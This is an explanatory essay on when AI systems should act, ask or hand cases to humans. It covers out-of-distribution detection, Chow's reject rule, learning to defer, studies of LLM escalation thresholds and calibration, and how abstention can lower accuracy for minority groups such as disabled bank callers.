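Real systems use hundreds or thousands of features, and with that many, both versions can fail. According to *CORE*, the estimate of normal variation can collapse, and a few known examples can become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, so that an unfamiliar case looks closer to familiar ones than it is.

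With any score, the operator has to trade missed cases against false alarms. Suppose the procedure does not fit 200 of a bank's 10,000 callers. A sensitive threshold might flag 180 of them, along with 1,960 of the other 9,800. A stricter threshold might flag only 100 of the 200 but raise just 196 false alarms. Even then, the procedure would fit about two thirds of the flagged callers, because callers it fits are so much more numerous. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask a short question, but not to block an account. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

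Even a detector that caught every unusual request would miss a caller who has only one name and asks for a new card, because the request is ordinary. The mismatch is between the caller's name and the bank's form.

### Why a model can be confident about an unfamiliar case

Softmax compares the known categories only with one another. It has no option for "none of these", and adding ten to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a caller tells the bank's classifier, "I lost my husband last week and I still have his card." The words "lost" and "card" could give "lost card" a probability of 99 per cent, because neither of the other two categories is plausible. A current language model would probably understand the sentence, but a small classifier may route the call before a language model receives it.

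A distance score may not help, because the classifier learned only the features that separate its three categories. Its training did not require it to distinguish bereavement from a missing card, so the sentence may land among the ordinary lost-card requests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes this objection to both families of scores. The operator wants to know whether an input is of an unfamiliar kind, but the scores test whether it produces unusual features or an unconfident prediction. Changing the threshold cannot fix this if the features do not separate familiar from unfamiliar cases.

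*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) cites earlier findings that networks often make high-confidence predictions about completely unrecognisable images. Its method divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters the input, which widens the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. The paper also explains that developers cannot train a network on every unfamiliar image because there are infinitely many.

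### The wheelchair user who travels backwards

A friend of Treviranus crosses intersections by pushing her wheelchair backwards, quickly but on an erratic path. Treviranus tested this scenario on several machine learning models designed to guide automated vehicles, and all of them would have driven on and hit her friend. The developers replied that the models needed more data about people in wheelchairs at intersections. When Treviranus retested models trained on much more of this data, she says in *We Count*, "they chose to run her over with greater confidence". She thinks the data had made the models confident that people in wheelchairs move forward.

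Treviranus is reporting an informal test, not a published experiment. She dates it to 2015 in *We Count* and to 2013 in the interview with This is HCD, and she doesn't name the models or give confidence figures in either. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), she predicts that machines will misunderstand a friend of hers who travels this way, but she doesn't mention a test.

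In the interview, Treviranus also says that others have retold the story inaccurately. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability & Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, presents it as anecdotal evidence and writes that the system failed to recognise the friend as a person. More pictures of wheelchair users might well correct that fault. But in Treviranus's own versions, the models predicted that a person in a wheelchair would move forward, and more examples of wheelchair users moving forward strengthened the mistake.

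The mechanism is plausible, although the test is undocumented. If all n cases so far have been alike, a simple statistical rule estimates the chance that the next one will match them as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 48 wheelchair users who all moved forward, the estimate is 98 per cent. After 4,998 it is 99.98 per cent. Including backward travellers in their true proportion would barely change this. If they made up one in a thousand, a perfectly calibrated model given only the fact that someone used a wheelchair would still wrongly predict, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that Treviranus's friend would move forward.

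This particular person's movements could correct the prediction. A customer-service agent likewise needs to give more weight to what a caller has just said and done than to what callers of that type usually do. More data can still help if it includes the missing kind of case and the model can tell that case apart from the others.

### Falling confidence during a task

An agent can also become less sure of success as it works. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proposes a running estimate of the agent's chance of success. The estimate starts from the agent's usual success rate, expressed as odds. Each new signal multiplies the odds by its frequency in successful attempts divided by its frequency in failed ones. If the agent normally succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. A signal half as common in successful attempts as in failed ones cuts the odds to 0.75 to 1,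 or a 43 per cent chance of success. A second such signal lowers the chance to 27 per cent.

Shaikh tested a simpler version of this idea on 257 programming tasks. A small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the code, and a model with 7 billion parameters could take over. The estimate used running averages of three measures of how certain the small model was about each word or symbol it produced. It was scored on how well it ranked attempts that would succeed above attempts that would fail, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.51 at the start and 0.76 by the end.

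Accuracy rose from 62 to 75 per cent when tasks were handed to the larger model whenever the estimate fell below 50 per cent. This happened in 37 per cent of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through. An accumulated estimate was also steadier than the small model's uncertainty at any one moment. For a stretch in the middle of the tasks, the small model was about as uncertain in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed.

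The method fails when the model is confidently wrong. In a separate simulation, Shaikh gave 30 per cent of the failing cases the same signals as successful ones. Accuracy dropped from 95 to 86 per cent, and the simulated agent handed over less often, although it needed help just as much.

The programming tasks came with automatic tests of whether the code worked, but in customer service, a bank may record a call as successful because the agent completed every step. An estimate trained on such records would predict completion, not whether callers got what they needed, so it would be high for people whose calls went smoothly but did not help them. Many commercial model services also do not provide the word-by-word probabilities that the method uses.

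### Guessing a disability or asking what would help

Slow replies or slurred speech can suggest that a caller is disabled, but the same behaviour can have many causes. A slow reply may come from a speech-generating device, a poor connection, a second language or a search for the right card. An agent that changed its behaviour on such a guess, without asking, would help some people who never disclose a disability and spare callers a question, but it would sometimes guess wrong. People make such mistakes too. According to Treviranus's 2017 article, her friend risks being grabbed at intersections by well-meaning pedestrians who doubt his competence or sobriety, turn his wheelchair round and push him back to the pavement.

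An agent that correctly guesses a person's disability may still not know what would help them. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analysed a survey in which 135 people who used canes, walkers, scooters or wheelchairs looked at photographs of pavement barriers and said whether they could get past. In only 36 of 260 combinations of photograph and mobility aid did at least 80 per cent of the people using that aid agree. Similarly, an agent that knows only that a caller has a speech impairment is unlikely to know whether they want more time, a keypad or a text chat.

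A wrong guess can do lasting harm because the bank may store the label, and other systems may use it long after the call. Even a correct label can expose someone to stigma. In hiring, software that infers a disability could create the same legal problem as asking about one. In *Disability, Bias, and AI*, Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) call for ways to challenge automated diagnoses and to opt out before a system makes them. Moura warns that disabled people already face excessive surveillance and argues that those who choose to share less data should not be worse off for it.

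Asking what would help avoids most of this. "Would you like more time, or would you rather use the keypad?" helps callers who are using a device, are on a bad line or are looking for a card, and none of them has to explain. A needless offer wastes a few seconds. If the customer agrees, the agent can also store the answer in a less revealing form, such as "wait 30 seconds for replies". Even that could identify the customer if very few others have the same setting.

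None of these studies compares an agent that guesses with one that asks, so the argument for asking is that behaviour and category predict a person's needs poorly. Asking can also fail, because a deaf caller won't hear a spoken question and some people don't know what would help until they have tried it. Asking everyone avoids singling anyone out, but at five seconds a call it would take almost 140 hours of callers' time for every 100,000 calls. A reasonable compromise is to ask when a caller's behaviour suggests that the procedure doesn't fit, and to rely on their answer rather than their behaviour to decide what they need.

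Some people will show none of these signs. A job applicant whose medication slows their reading may finish a timed test, score poorly and say nothing. No step fails, no answer contradicts the form, and the score is within the normal range. The applicant would have done better only if the operator had asked beforehand whether the test needed a time limit.

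## How to decide between proceeding, asking and handing over

Signs that a procedure does not fit someone are rarely conclusive. After three prompts without an answer, the bank's agent might estimate a 55 per cent chance that no genuine customer is on the line. It could end the call, ask a different question, switch to text or bring in a member of staff. The best choice depends on how likely each option is to go wrong and how much harm that would cause.

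### A threshold set by costs

Part of this calculation comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which derives the best rule for when a pattern-recognition program should refuse to classify an input. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju apply the same reasoning to agents. They assign a cost of c_w to a wrong action, c_l to a hand-over and zero to a correct action. The hand-over cost is mostly the time of the person who takes the case.

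If the agent has a probability p of being right, it has a probability 1 − p of being wrong. Acting therefore costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while handing over always costs c_l. Acting is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_l, which rearranges to:

act if p ≥ 1 − c_l / c_w

The threshold for acting depends only on how bad a mistake is relative to a hand-over. If a mistake is twice as bad, the agent should act when it is at least 50 per cent likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75 per cent if a mistake is four times as bad, 90 per cent if it is ten times as bad, and 98 per cent if it is fifty times as bad. If a hand-over is as bad as a mistake, the threshold is zero and the agent should never hand over.

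As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the agent only has to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 80 per cent, probabilities of 88 and 96 per cent lead to the same decision. Rough estimates are good enough for clear cases, but near the threshold a small error can change the decision.

The costs of handing over and of making a mistake can also vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that depends on the individual case. A wrongly refused card might be four times as bad as a hand-over for a customer with a second bank account but ten times as bad for one without, which raises the threshold from 75 to 90 per cent. The higher threshold quantifies the extra care that Cen and Raghavan ask for when the possible harm is serious.

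The probability has to describe the whole task. Suppose an agent must identify a caller, confirm an address and order the right card, and has a 90 per cent chance of getting each step right. Each step clears a 75 per cent threshold, but if the errors are independent, the chance of getting all three right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent, which falls below it. In practice the errors are often linked, so multiplying can be misleading too. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' own confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

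### Coverage and selective accuracy

Raising the threshold makes the agent hand over more cases, so its coverage falls. Its selective accuracy normally rises because it keeps the cases it is most sure of. In an invented example, a well-calibrated agent takes 1,000 calls. It is 95 per cent sure of the right action in 600 of them, 80 per cent sure in 200, and 60 per cent sure in the other 200. A mistake counts as a loss of 4 and a hand-over as a loss of 1.

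| Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Mistakes | Hand-overs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85% | 150 | 0 | 600 |
| 75% | 80% | 91% | 70 | 200 | 480 |
| 90% | 60% | 95% | 30 | 400 | 520 |

The 75 per cent threshold is cheapest, as the formula predicts. The stricter agent is more accurate on the calls it keeps, but it hands over 200 calls that it would usually have handled correctly.

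Few operators can state these costs, because they come in different units. A hand-over uses minutes of staff time, and a mistake may leave someone without money for a week. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, note this difficulty and examine two ways round it. An operator can limit the error rate on the cases the system handles and maximise the share it handles, or set a minimum share and minimise errors. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, in which the system ranks cases by expected loss and acts on those below a cut-off.

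A coverage target therefore implies a view about how bad a hand-over is compared with a mistake, even if nobody has discussed it. In the example, a bank that wants the agent to handle every call makes it act even when it is only 60 per cent sure. That is sensible only if a hand-over is at least 40 per cent as bad as a mistake. A manager who sets the target to save staff time has also judged how much harm to customers is acceptable.

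The Stanford AI Lab found, however, that abstaining can raise average accuracy while failing to help, or even harming, particular groups.

### When the human may also be wrong

Chow's rule gives every hand-over the same fixed penalty, whoever receives the case. But the human may make mistakes too, and may be better at some cases than others. *Learning to defer* trains a system to take this into account. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a skin cancer detection model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

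If h is the human's chance of being right on this case, a hand-over costs c_l plus (1 − h) × c_w on average. The rule becomes:

act if p ≥ h − c_l / c_w

When the human is always right, h is 1 and this reduces to Chow's rule. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the version with no penalty for asking the human, in which the system should defer whenever the human is at least as likely as the model to be right.

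Madras and colleagues tested the idea by using records of American criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend. They simulated a human decision-maker who had information the model lacked, then reversed 30 per cent of the human's predictions about defendants younger than average, which made the human less accurate overall than the model. A system that had learned to defer sent the human more cases of older defendants and fewer of younger ones. The best combinations of model and human were more accurate than either alone.

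Mozannar and Sontag argue that the model and the hand-over rule should be trained together, so that the model can concentrate on cases the human finds hard. In one test, the system sorted small photographs into ten categories and could defer to a simulated person who was right 95.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers estimated the model's and the person's confidence separately, the model handled 79 per cent of the images and the whole system was 95.1 per cent accurate. With their method, the model handled only 52 per cent, but the system's accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent. The comparison counted only errors, not the person's time.

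These experiments used simulated humans, whose strengths are easier to learn than those of a changing team of bank staff. Deferring to a good human can also make a system less fair. When Mozannar and Sontag tested the separate-confidence method on hateful and offensive tweets, deferring to a simulated expert with little bias roughly doubled the system's racial gap in false accusations.

In practice, whether the bank's agent should hand over a call depends on whether staff would do better with that particular caller. A staff member who hangs up after eight seconds of silence would do no better than the agent. For someone who uses a speech-generating device, a text channel may be more useful than even a patient staff member.

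### The lost bank card in numbers

In the earlier example, the third prompt has just timed out for the customer with the speech-generating device. Suppose that ending the call is right 55 per cent of the time, because nobody is there or the caller is an impostor. In the other 45 per cent, a genuine customer loses the chance to replace a card that someone else may be using. We give that mistake a harm score of 4 and a hand-over to staff a score of 1, which includes the customer's wait. For simplicity, we assume that staff always reach the right result.

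The threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. At 0.55 the agent should hand over, because ending the call has an expected loss of 0.45 × 4 = 1.8.

Now suppose the agent is overconfident by 0.25 and puts its chance of being right at 0.80. It expects an average loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 from ending the call, which is less than the loss of 1 from handing over, so it ends the call. But its true chance of being right is 0.55, so the average loss is actually 0.45 × 4 = 1.8. An agent with this bias would act whenever its true chance of being right was above 0.50, although the threshold should be 0.75. An agent underconfident by 0.25 would hand over every call unless it was certain to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected loss rises with the size of such a bias in either direction.

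A slow queue can change the decision even when nothing about the caller has changed. If staff are so busy that the loss from a hand-over rises to 3, the threshold falls to 0.25 and ending the call looks better, with a loss of 1.8. But ending the call is no better for a genuine customer than before; the bank has only made handing over worse. If the bank kept cutting staff, the threshold would keep falling and more wrongly ended calls would look justified. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) recognises that human attention is limited, but an operator that chose the limit should not treat it as a fact about the customer.

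The result also depends on whether the bank counts harm to the customer. A customer who gets cut off may never complain, so the bank's share of the harm from a mistake might be only 0.5, while the customer bears the other 3.5. If the bank used 0.5 for a mistake and 1 for a hand-over, the threshold would be 1 − 1/0.5, or −1, and its agent would never hand over, however unsure it was. That policy would be indefensible even though the arithmetic is correct, so the value for a mistake has to include the harm to the customer.

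Suppose the agent can also move the caller to a text channel, which adds a loss of 0.3 in time and effort and leads to the right result in 92 per cent of such calls. The average loss is 0.3 + 0.08 × 4 = 0.62, which is lower than for ending the call or handing over.

| Option | Cost with a normal queue | Cost with a slow queue |
|---|---|---|
| End the call | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Hand over to staff | 1 | 3 |
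| Switch to text | 0.62 | 0.62 |

An agent that could only act or hand over would never find the option with the lowest average loss, even if it knew its own accuracy perfectly. Better calibration would help it choose between acting, with a loss of 1.8, and handing over, with a loss of 1, but a text channel would reduce the loss to 0.62. If the agent could also tell when the text channel had failed and then hand over, the average loss with a normal queue would fall to 0.3 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.38.

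### When a question is worth asking

A question is useful if the answer could change what the agent does and the expected benefit is greater than the downside of asking. The bank's agent could say, "Press any key if you need more time." Suppose the downside of asking is 0.1, and nine in ten genuine customers press a key, get more time and complete the call. An impostor who presses a key still doesn't know the passphrase.

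If nobody presses a key, the chance that ending the call is right rises from 55 to 92 per cent. That is above the threshold, so the agent can hang up. It wrongly cuts off only 4.5 per cent of all these callers, for an average loss of 0.045 × 4 = 0.18. Asking the question adds 0.10, bringing the total to 0.28, even lower than for the text route.

But the low average depends on most genuine customers being able to respond. Asking doesn't help a customer who cannot hear the question or reach the keypad, and it makes the agent more confident when it hangs up on them. The agent could reduce this risk by also asking another way, such as by texting the number on file.

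Lin and colleagues describe methods for choosing the question whose answer is expected to remove the most uncertainty about what the user wants. That question may not be about whatever the agent is least sure of. Lin and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about the user's intention, which the user can resolve, from missing facts that the user may not know. For example, a caller can say whether they want a replacement card or only a temporary block, but they probably can't say why the bank's lookup rejected their name, and asking would only use up their patience.

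Lin and colleagues also discuss a more general rule that compares interventions by how much each would improve the outcome. The agent should choose an intervention when the improvement outweighs its drawbacks. Chow's rule is the special case in which abstaining is the only available intervention and its result is always equally good, so the agent can decide from its risk of failure alone.

With more options, two callers can need different treatment even if the agent estimates the same risk of failure for both, say 45 per cent. One may need only a longer pause. For the other, the agent may already have cancelled the old card and posted a new one to the wrong address, so a longer pause would not help.

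The second caller needed help earlier. Waiting can give an agent more evidence, but it can also let an irreversible step go through. Shaikh adds a penalty for every step the agent takes before it stops or escalates. The penalty is for computing time, but a bank could count the customer's time in the same way. The eight-second prompts would then add to the penalty, and repeating a prompt that had failed twice would be harder to justify.

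### Whether language models follow the rule

A model can report that it is unsure and answer anyway. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models released in 2025. The models were told how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. A correct answer earned one point and abstaining earned none. With a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 per cent sure. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models barely changed how often they abstained. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

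Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold outside the model, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this improved all ten models' average scores at penalties of 10 or more. But every score remained below zero because the stated confidence was much too high, so each model would have done better by abstaining on every question. Ordinary software can compare a model's stated confidence with the threshold, but it will make the wrong decision if that confidence is wrong.

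DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied the choice between acting and escalating more directly. They tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one each from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and the Qwen family. The four main tasks used records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

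In each trial, the model first made a prediction, usually with the help of an accuracy signal. This signal was a sentence giving a result from a decision tree (a simple statistical method that sorts cases into groups) based on past data, for example that lenders approved 91 per cent of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model then saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. Each condition normally had 250 trials.

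All eight models escalated less when the signal indicated higher accuracy, but they differed widely in how much accuracy they required. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's choices and found the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was about 54 per cent for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, 81 per cent for the larger Qwen model and 85 per cent for Mistral Small. GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick were above 90 per cent. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the threshold was above 100 per cent, so according to the fitted line they would escalate more than half the time even when the prediction was certain to be right.

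Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano was much more cautious than the larger GPT-5-mini, but the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one. A bank that switched to another model from the same developer could therefore change how many callers reach a human, even if its procedure stayed the same.

To measure the models' confidence in their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the signal and compared each model's escalation rate with its earlier choices. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 per cent). Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average confidence, 97 per cent, but also one of the highest thresholds, so overconfidence did not always make a model act too readily.

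### Prompting and fine-tuning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct two of the models. As in the bank-card example, a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, so a model should have escalated whenever the accuracy for that kind of case was below 75 per cent. They told the models this cost ratio, gave them more room to reason before answering, or did both. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

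| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The Qwen model's choices between acting and escalating improved only with both changes. With reasoning alone, its predictions improved, but it also escalated less, so its choices were no better. Either change alone helped GPT-5-mini, perhaps because its lowest setting still allows some reasoning. Even with both changes, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly in about one in eight cases. The trials with extra reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so small differences are weak evidence.

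Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, worked much better when the model had the signal. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation, reading the accuracy from the signal, working out the error rate, multiplying it by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1. If the signal gave 70 per cent accuracy and a mistake cost four times as much as escalating, the result was 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is above 1, so the model should escalate.

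The training covered three of the tasks and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The fine-tuned model chose correctly every time in all but one combination of task and wording, where it scored 98.3 per cent. It also scored 100 per cent on the film task, which was not in its training, so it had learned a procedure that carried over to a new subject.

When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the signal, accuracy fell to about 84 per cent on the two tasks they checked. The model still followed the procedure and did the arithmetic correctly, but it invented the accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. At extreme cost ratios this did little harm, because any plausible figure led to the same choice. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75 per cent, the model was right only 48 to 68 per cent of the time.

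The high scores are good evidence that a small model can learn to weigh consequences consistently, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise when it is likely to be wrong, because the researchers told it how likely that was. In the bank-card example, a model that made up a figure of 80 per cent would end the call, just as the overconfident agent did.

### Why unusual people have no accuracy signal

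The signal in these experiments summarised many past cases. A lender with thousands of applicants with high credit scores can calculate how often it approved them, but the bank may have records of only three callers with speech-generating devices. If its agent decided correctly for two of them, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 9 to 99 per cent. That range is far too wide to show whether the agent is above a 75 per cent threshold. The bank would need nearly 90 similar calls to estimate an accuracy of around 65 per cent to within ten percentage points.

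The lack of a signal often isn't obvious, because the system has a figure for a larger group. Suppose the bank knows that ending the call is right for 80 per cent of callers who miss three prompts. It might be right for almost none of those who use a speech-generating device. If the agent doesn't know the caller is using one, it will apply the 80 per cent figure and hang up. The driving models Treviranus tested made a similar mistake when they predicted that her friend would move forward like other wheelchair users.

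A single threshold for everyone makes this worse. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, explain that such a threshold depends on the system's confidence being equally reliable for every kind of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different categories. But the bank lacks the data to set a separate threshold for its most unusual customers.

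Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution cases from ambiguous ones, where the system has seen similar inputs but they do not point clearly to one answer. Many classifiers' confidence scores can reveal only ambiguity, so a classifier could confidently sort the bereaved caller under "lost card". Language models may be more cautious when a question is visibly difficult. On an extra set of ethical dilemmas about self-driving cars, the six models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested escalated at least 68 per cent of the time, with or without a signal. That caution may not extend to a request to replace a lost card, which looks routine whoever makes it.

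An agent that lacks a reliable probability can still compare its options across a range of plausible probabilities. With the costs in the bank-card example, switching to text is better than ending the call unless the agent is at least 84.5 per cent likely to be right to hang up. If it knows only that this probability is between 30 and 80 per cent, it should offer text. The agent also needs some idea of how often switching to text works, because if it succeeded in less than 82.5 per cent of these calls, a hand-over through a normal queue would be better.

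## Why abstaining can make things worse for the people it should protect

An agent that passes its least certain cases to staff is usually more accurate, on average, on the cases it keeps. But it can be confidently wrong about unusual people. For example, it may mistake a speech-device user's silence for an empty line. It then hands over ordinary cases it found difficult and keeps the unusual ones it has misjudged.

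### When average accuracy rises and a group's accuracy falls

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. Each collection contained a misleading clue to the right answer. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the models had to classify people's hair as blond or not blond. Blond hair was much more common among the women, so a model could do well by using gender as a clue. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men.

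The models abstained whenever their confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five collections, but on CelebA it reduced accuracy for the group the models handled worst, which tended to be blond men. The more confident a model was about someone in that group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

In the X-ray collection, the models had to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often drain this fluid with a chest tube, so a model could learn to detect the tube instead. It would then miss patients who had fluid but no tube, including some who had not yet been diagnosed or treated. As the models abstained more, accuracy for the worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others. The same happened with bird photographs and online comments. On the fifth collection, which tested whether one sentence follows from another, every group improved, but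 unequally. When the models abstained on half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent in the next worst.

These models were much smaller than the ones behind current agents, so the figures do not apply to a bank. The cause may still apply, because "silence means nobody is there" is also a shortcut that works for most calls.

### A worked example

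In an invented example, an agent decides 1,000 cases, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The operator then lets it abstain on the 150 cases it is least sure about. Of these, 100 are majority cases, and the agent would have got 40 right and 60 wrong. The other 50 are minority cases, and it would have got 30 right and 20 wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deciding every case** | | | |
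| Majority | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Minority | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Everyone | 850 | 150 | 85% |
| **After abstaining on 150** | | | |
| Majority | 770 | 30 | 96% |
| Minority | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Everyone | 780 | 70 | 92% |

Jones and colleagues compared their models with an imaginary system that keeps as many right and wrong answers in total, but chooses which to keep without regard to group. In this example, it would keep 780 of every 850 right answers and 70 of every 150 wrong ones in both groups. Minority accuracy would rise to 57 per cent instead of falling to 20. On all five collections, the real models did worse than the imaginary system on the worst group.

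The minority may not be worse off overall, even though the agent's accuracy on the cases it decides for them has fallen to 20 per cent. The agent now makes 40 mistakes about its members instead of 60, and staff decide the other 50 cases. The agent would have got 30 of those right, so the minority is worse off overall only if staff get fewer than 30 right. But four in five of the members whose cases the agent still decides get the wrong result, and an operator who trusts the system's reported accuracy of 92 per cent may see little reason to check those decisions.

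### Confidence margins

Whether abstaining helps a group depends on how confident the agent is when it is right about that group and when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues combine the two in a number called the margin. If a model gives its chosen answer to a yes-or-no question a probability p, its confidence is:

c = ½ ln(p / (1 − p))

This is 0 when p is 50 per cent, 1.1 at 90 per cent and 2.3 at 99 per cent. The margin is c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong, so a confident mistake has a large negative margin. With a threshold of τ, the model abstains on every case whose margin lies between −τ and τ. Its selective accuracy is:

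A(τ) = R / (R + W)

Here R is the share of cases with margins of at least τ, and W is the share with margins of −τ or lower. Raising τ shrinks both, and accuracy improves only if W shrinks by a larger proportion than R.

Suppose each group's margins form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The majority's curve is centred on 1.28, so the model is right 90 per cent of the time before it abstains. With τ at 1, its accuracy on the cases it still answers rises to 98 per cent. The minority's curve is centred on −0.25, and the same threshold lowers accuracy from 40 per cent to 32 per cent. Because a bell curve thins out faster farther from its centre, the threshold removes a larger share of whichever answers are less common in each group, which are the wrong ones for the majority and the right ones for the minority.

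Jones and colleagues prove this for any symmetric distribution that is left-log-concave, as bell curves are. Raising the threshold keeps improving a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts at 50 per cent or more, and keeps reducing it if it starts lower.

However, starting above 50 per cent accuracy does not guarantee that abstaining will help a group if the distribution of its margins is lopsided. For the worst groups in the bird and X-ray collections, accuracy started above 50 per cent, rose, and then fell as the models abstained more. The margins for these groups had a longer tail on the side of incorrect predictions, a case the proof does not cover.

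### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model to minimise the loss of the group whose average loss is currently highest, instead of the average loss over everyone. When Jones and colleagues trained models this way, the groups had similar accuracy before any abstention, and the worst group's accuracy rose consistently as the models abstained more often.

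Group DRO requires a group label for each training case, and it does not always narrow the gap between groups. *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2021) compared groups by precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right. On the X-rays, the gap in precision, summed over all levels of coverage, was 0.064 with ordinary training and 0.080 with group DRO.

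### Making confidence mean the same for everyone

Lee and colleagues propose a different remedy, based on a condition called sufficiency. Let Φ(X) be the features a model extracts from a case, Y the right answer and D the person's group. Sufficiency requires that:

Y ⊥ D | Φ(X)

If a person's group adds no information about the right answer once the features are known, the model's scores can be calibrated within every group and not only on average. Abstaining below 80 per cent confidence then removes the cases in each group that the model is most likely to get wrong. Lee and colleagues prove that, in this case, accuracy and precision rise in every group as the threshold rises.

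Lee and colleagues approach this condition by training a separate predictor for each group on the same features. They penalise the features whenever the predictor for a person's own group does better than one drawn at random. If all the predictors agree, knowing a person's group no longer changes the prediction.

This reduced the X-ray gap to 0.031. It also reduced the gap from 0.220 to 0.021 on census records used to predict income, which the researchers had deliberately biased by deleting all but 50 people of one sex in one income band. Average accuracy across all levels of coverage fell from 0.931 to 0.887 on the census records but improved on the other three collections.

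The problem also arises when a system predicts a number. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) predicted annual medical expenses for 662 women and 338 men. As the system abstained more, its error fell for women but rose for men. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which the same measurement signalled high uncertainty for 90 per cent of people and low uncertainty for the rest. The system mostly learned the majority's pattern, so it abstained on the minority cases that were easier to predict. They show that sufficiency, or a weaker condition that matches only the average and spread of outcomes across groups, makes every group's error fall as the system abstains more.

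Even so, every group can improve without the groups becoming equal. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) explains that a single threshold generally leaves groups with different precision, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated for each group. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a group whose scores are all 95 per cent will get far fewer wrong decisions than a group whose scores are all 80 per cent. The paper's correction requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.

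Sufficiency also assumes the recorded answers are correct. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) warns that if those answers reflect past bias, enforcing sufficiency may perpetuate it. If a bank's records label every silent call "no customer", a model can satisfy sufficiency and still hang up on people who use speech devices.

### When nobody knows who is in the group

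Group DRO and the methods of Lee and Shah need group labels only during training, but operators often lack disability labels even then, because many people never disclose a disability. In the worked example, an operator without labels would see overall accuracy rise from 85 to 92 per cent but could not see the group's accuracy fall from 40 to 20 per cent.

A broad label might not help much either. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that methods for fair abstention usually check only coarse groups and can miss gaps between finer ones. A bank that compared disabled with non-disabled customers could easily overlook the few who use speech-generating devices. The paper proposes abstaining on a subgroup only when the data give enough evidence to reject both possible fixed answers for it. This avoids turning people away just because their group is small, but three callers would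 probably never provide enough evidence for the system to abstain.

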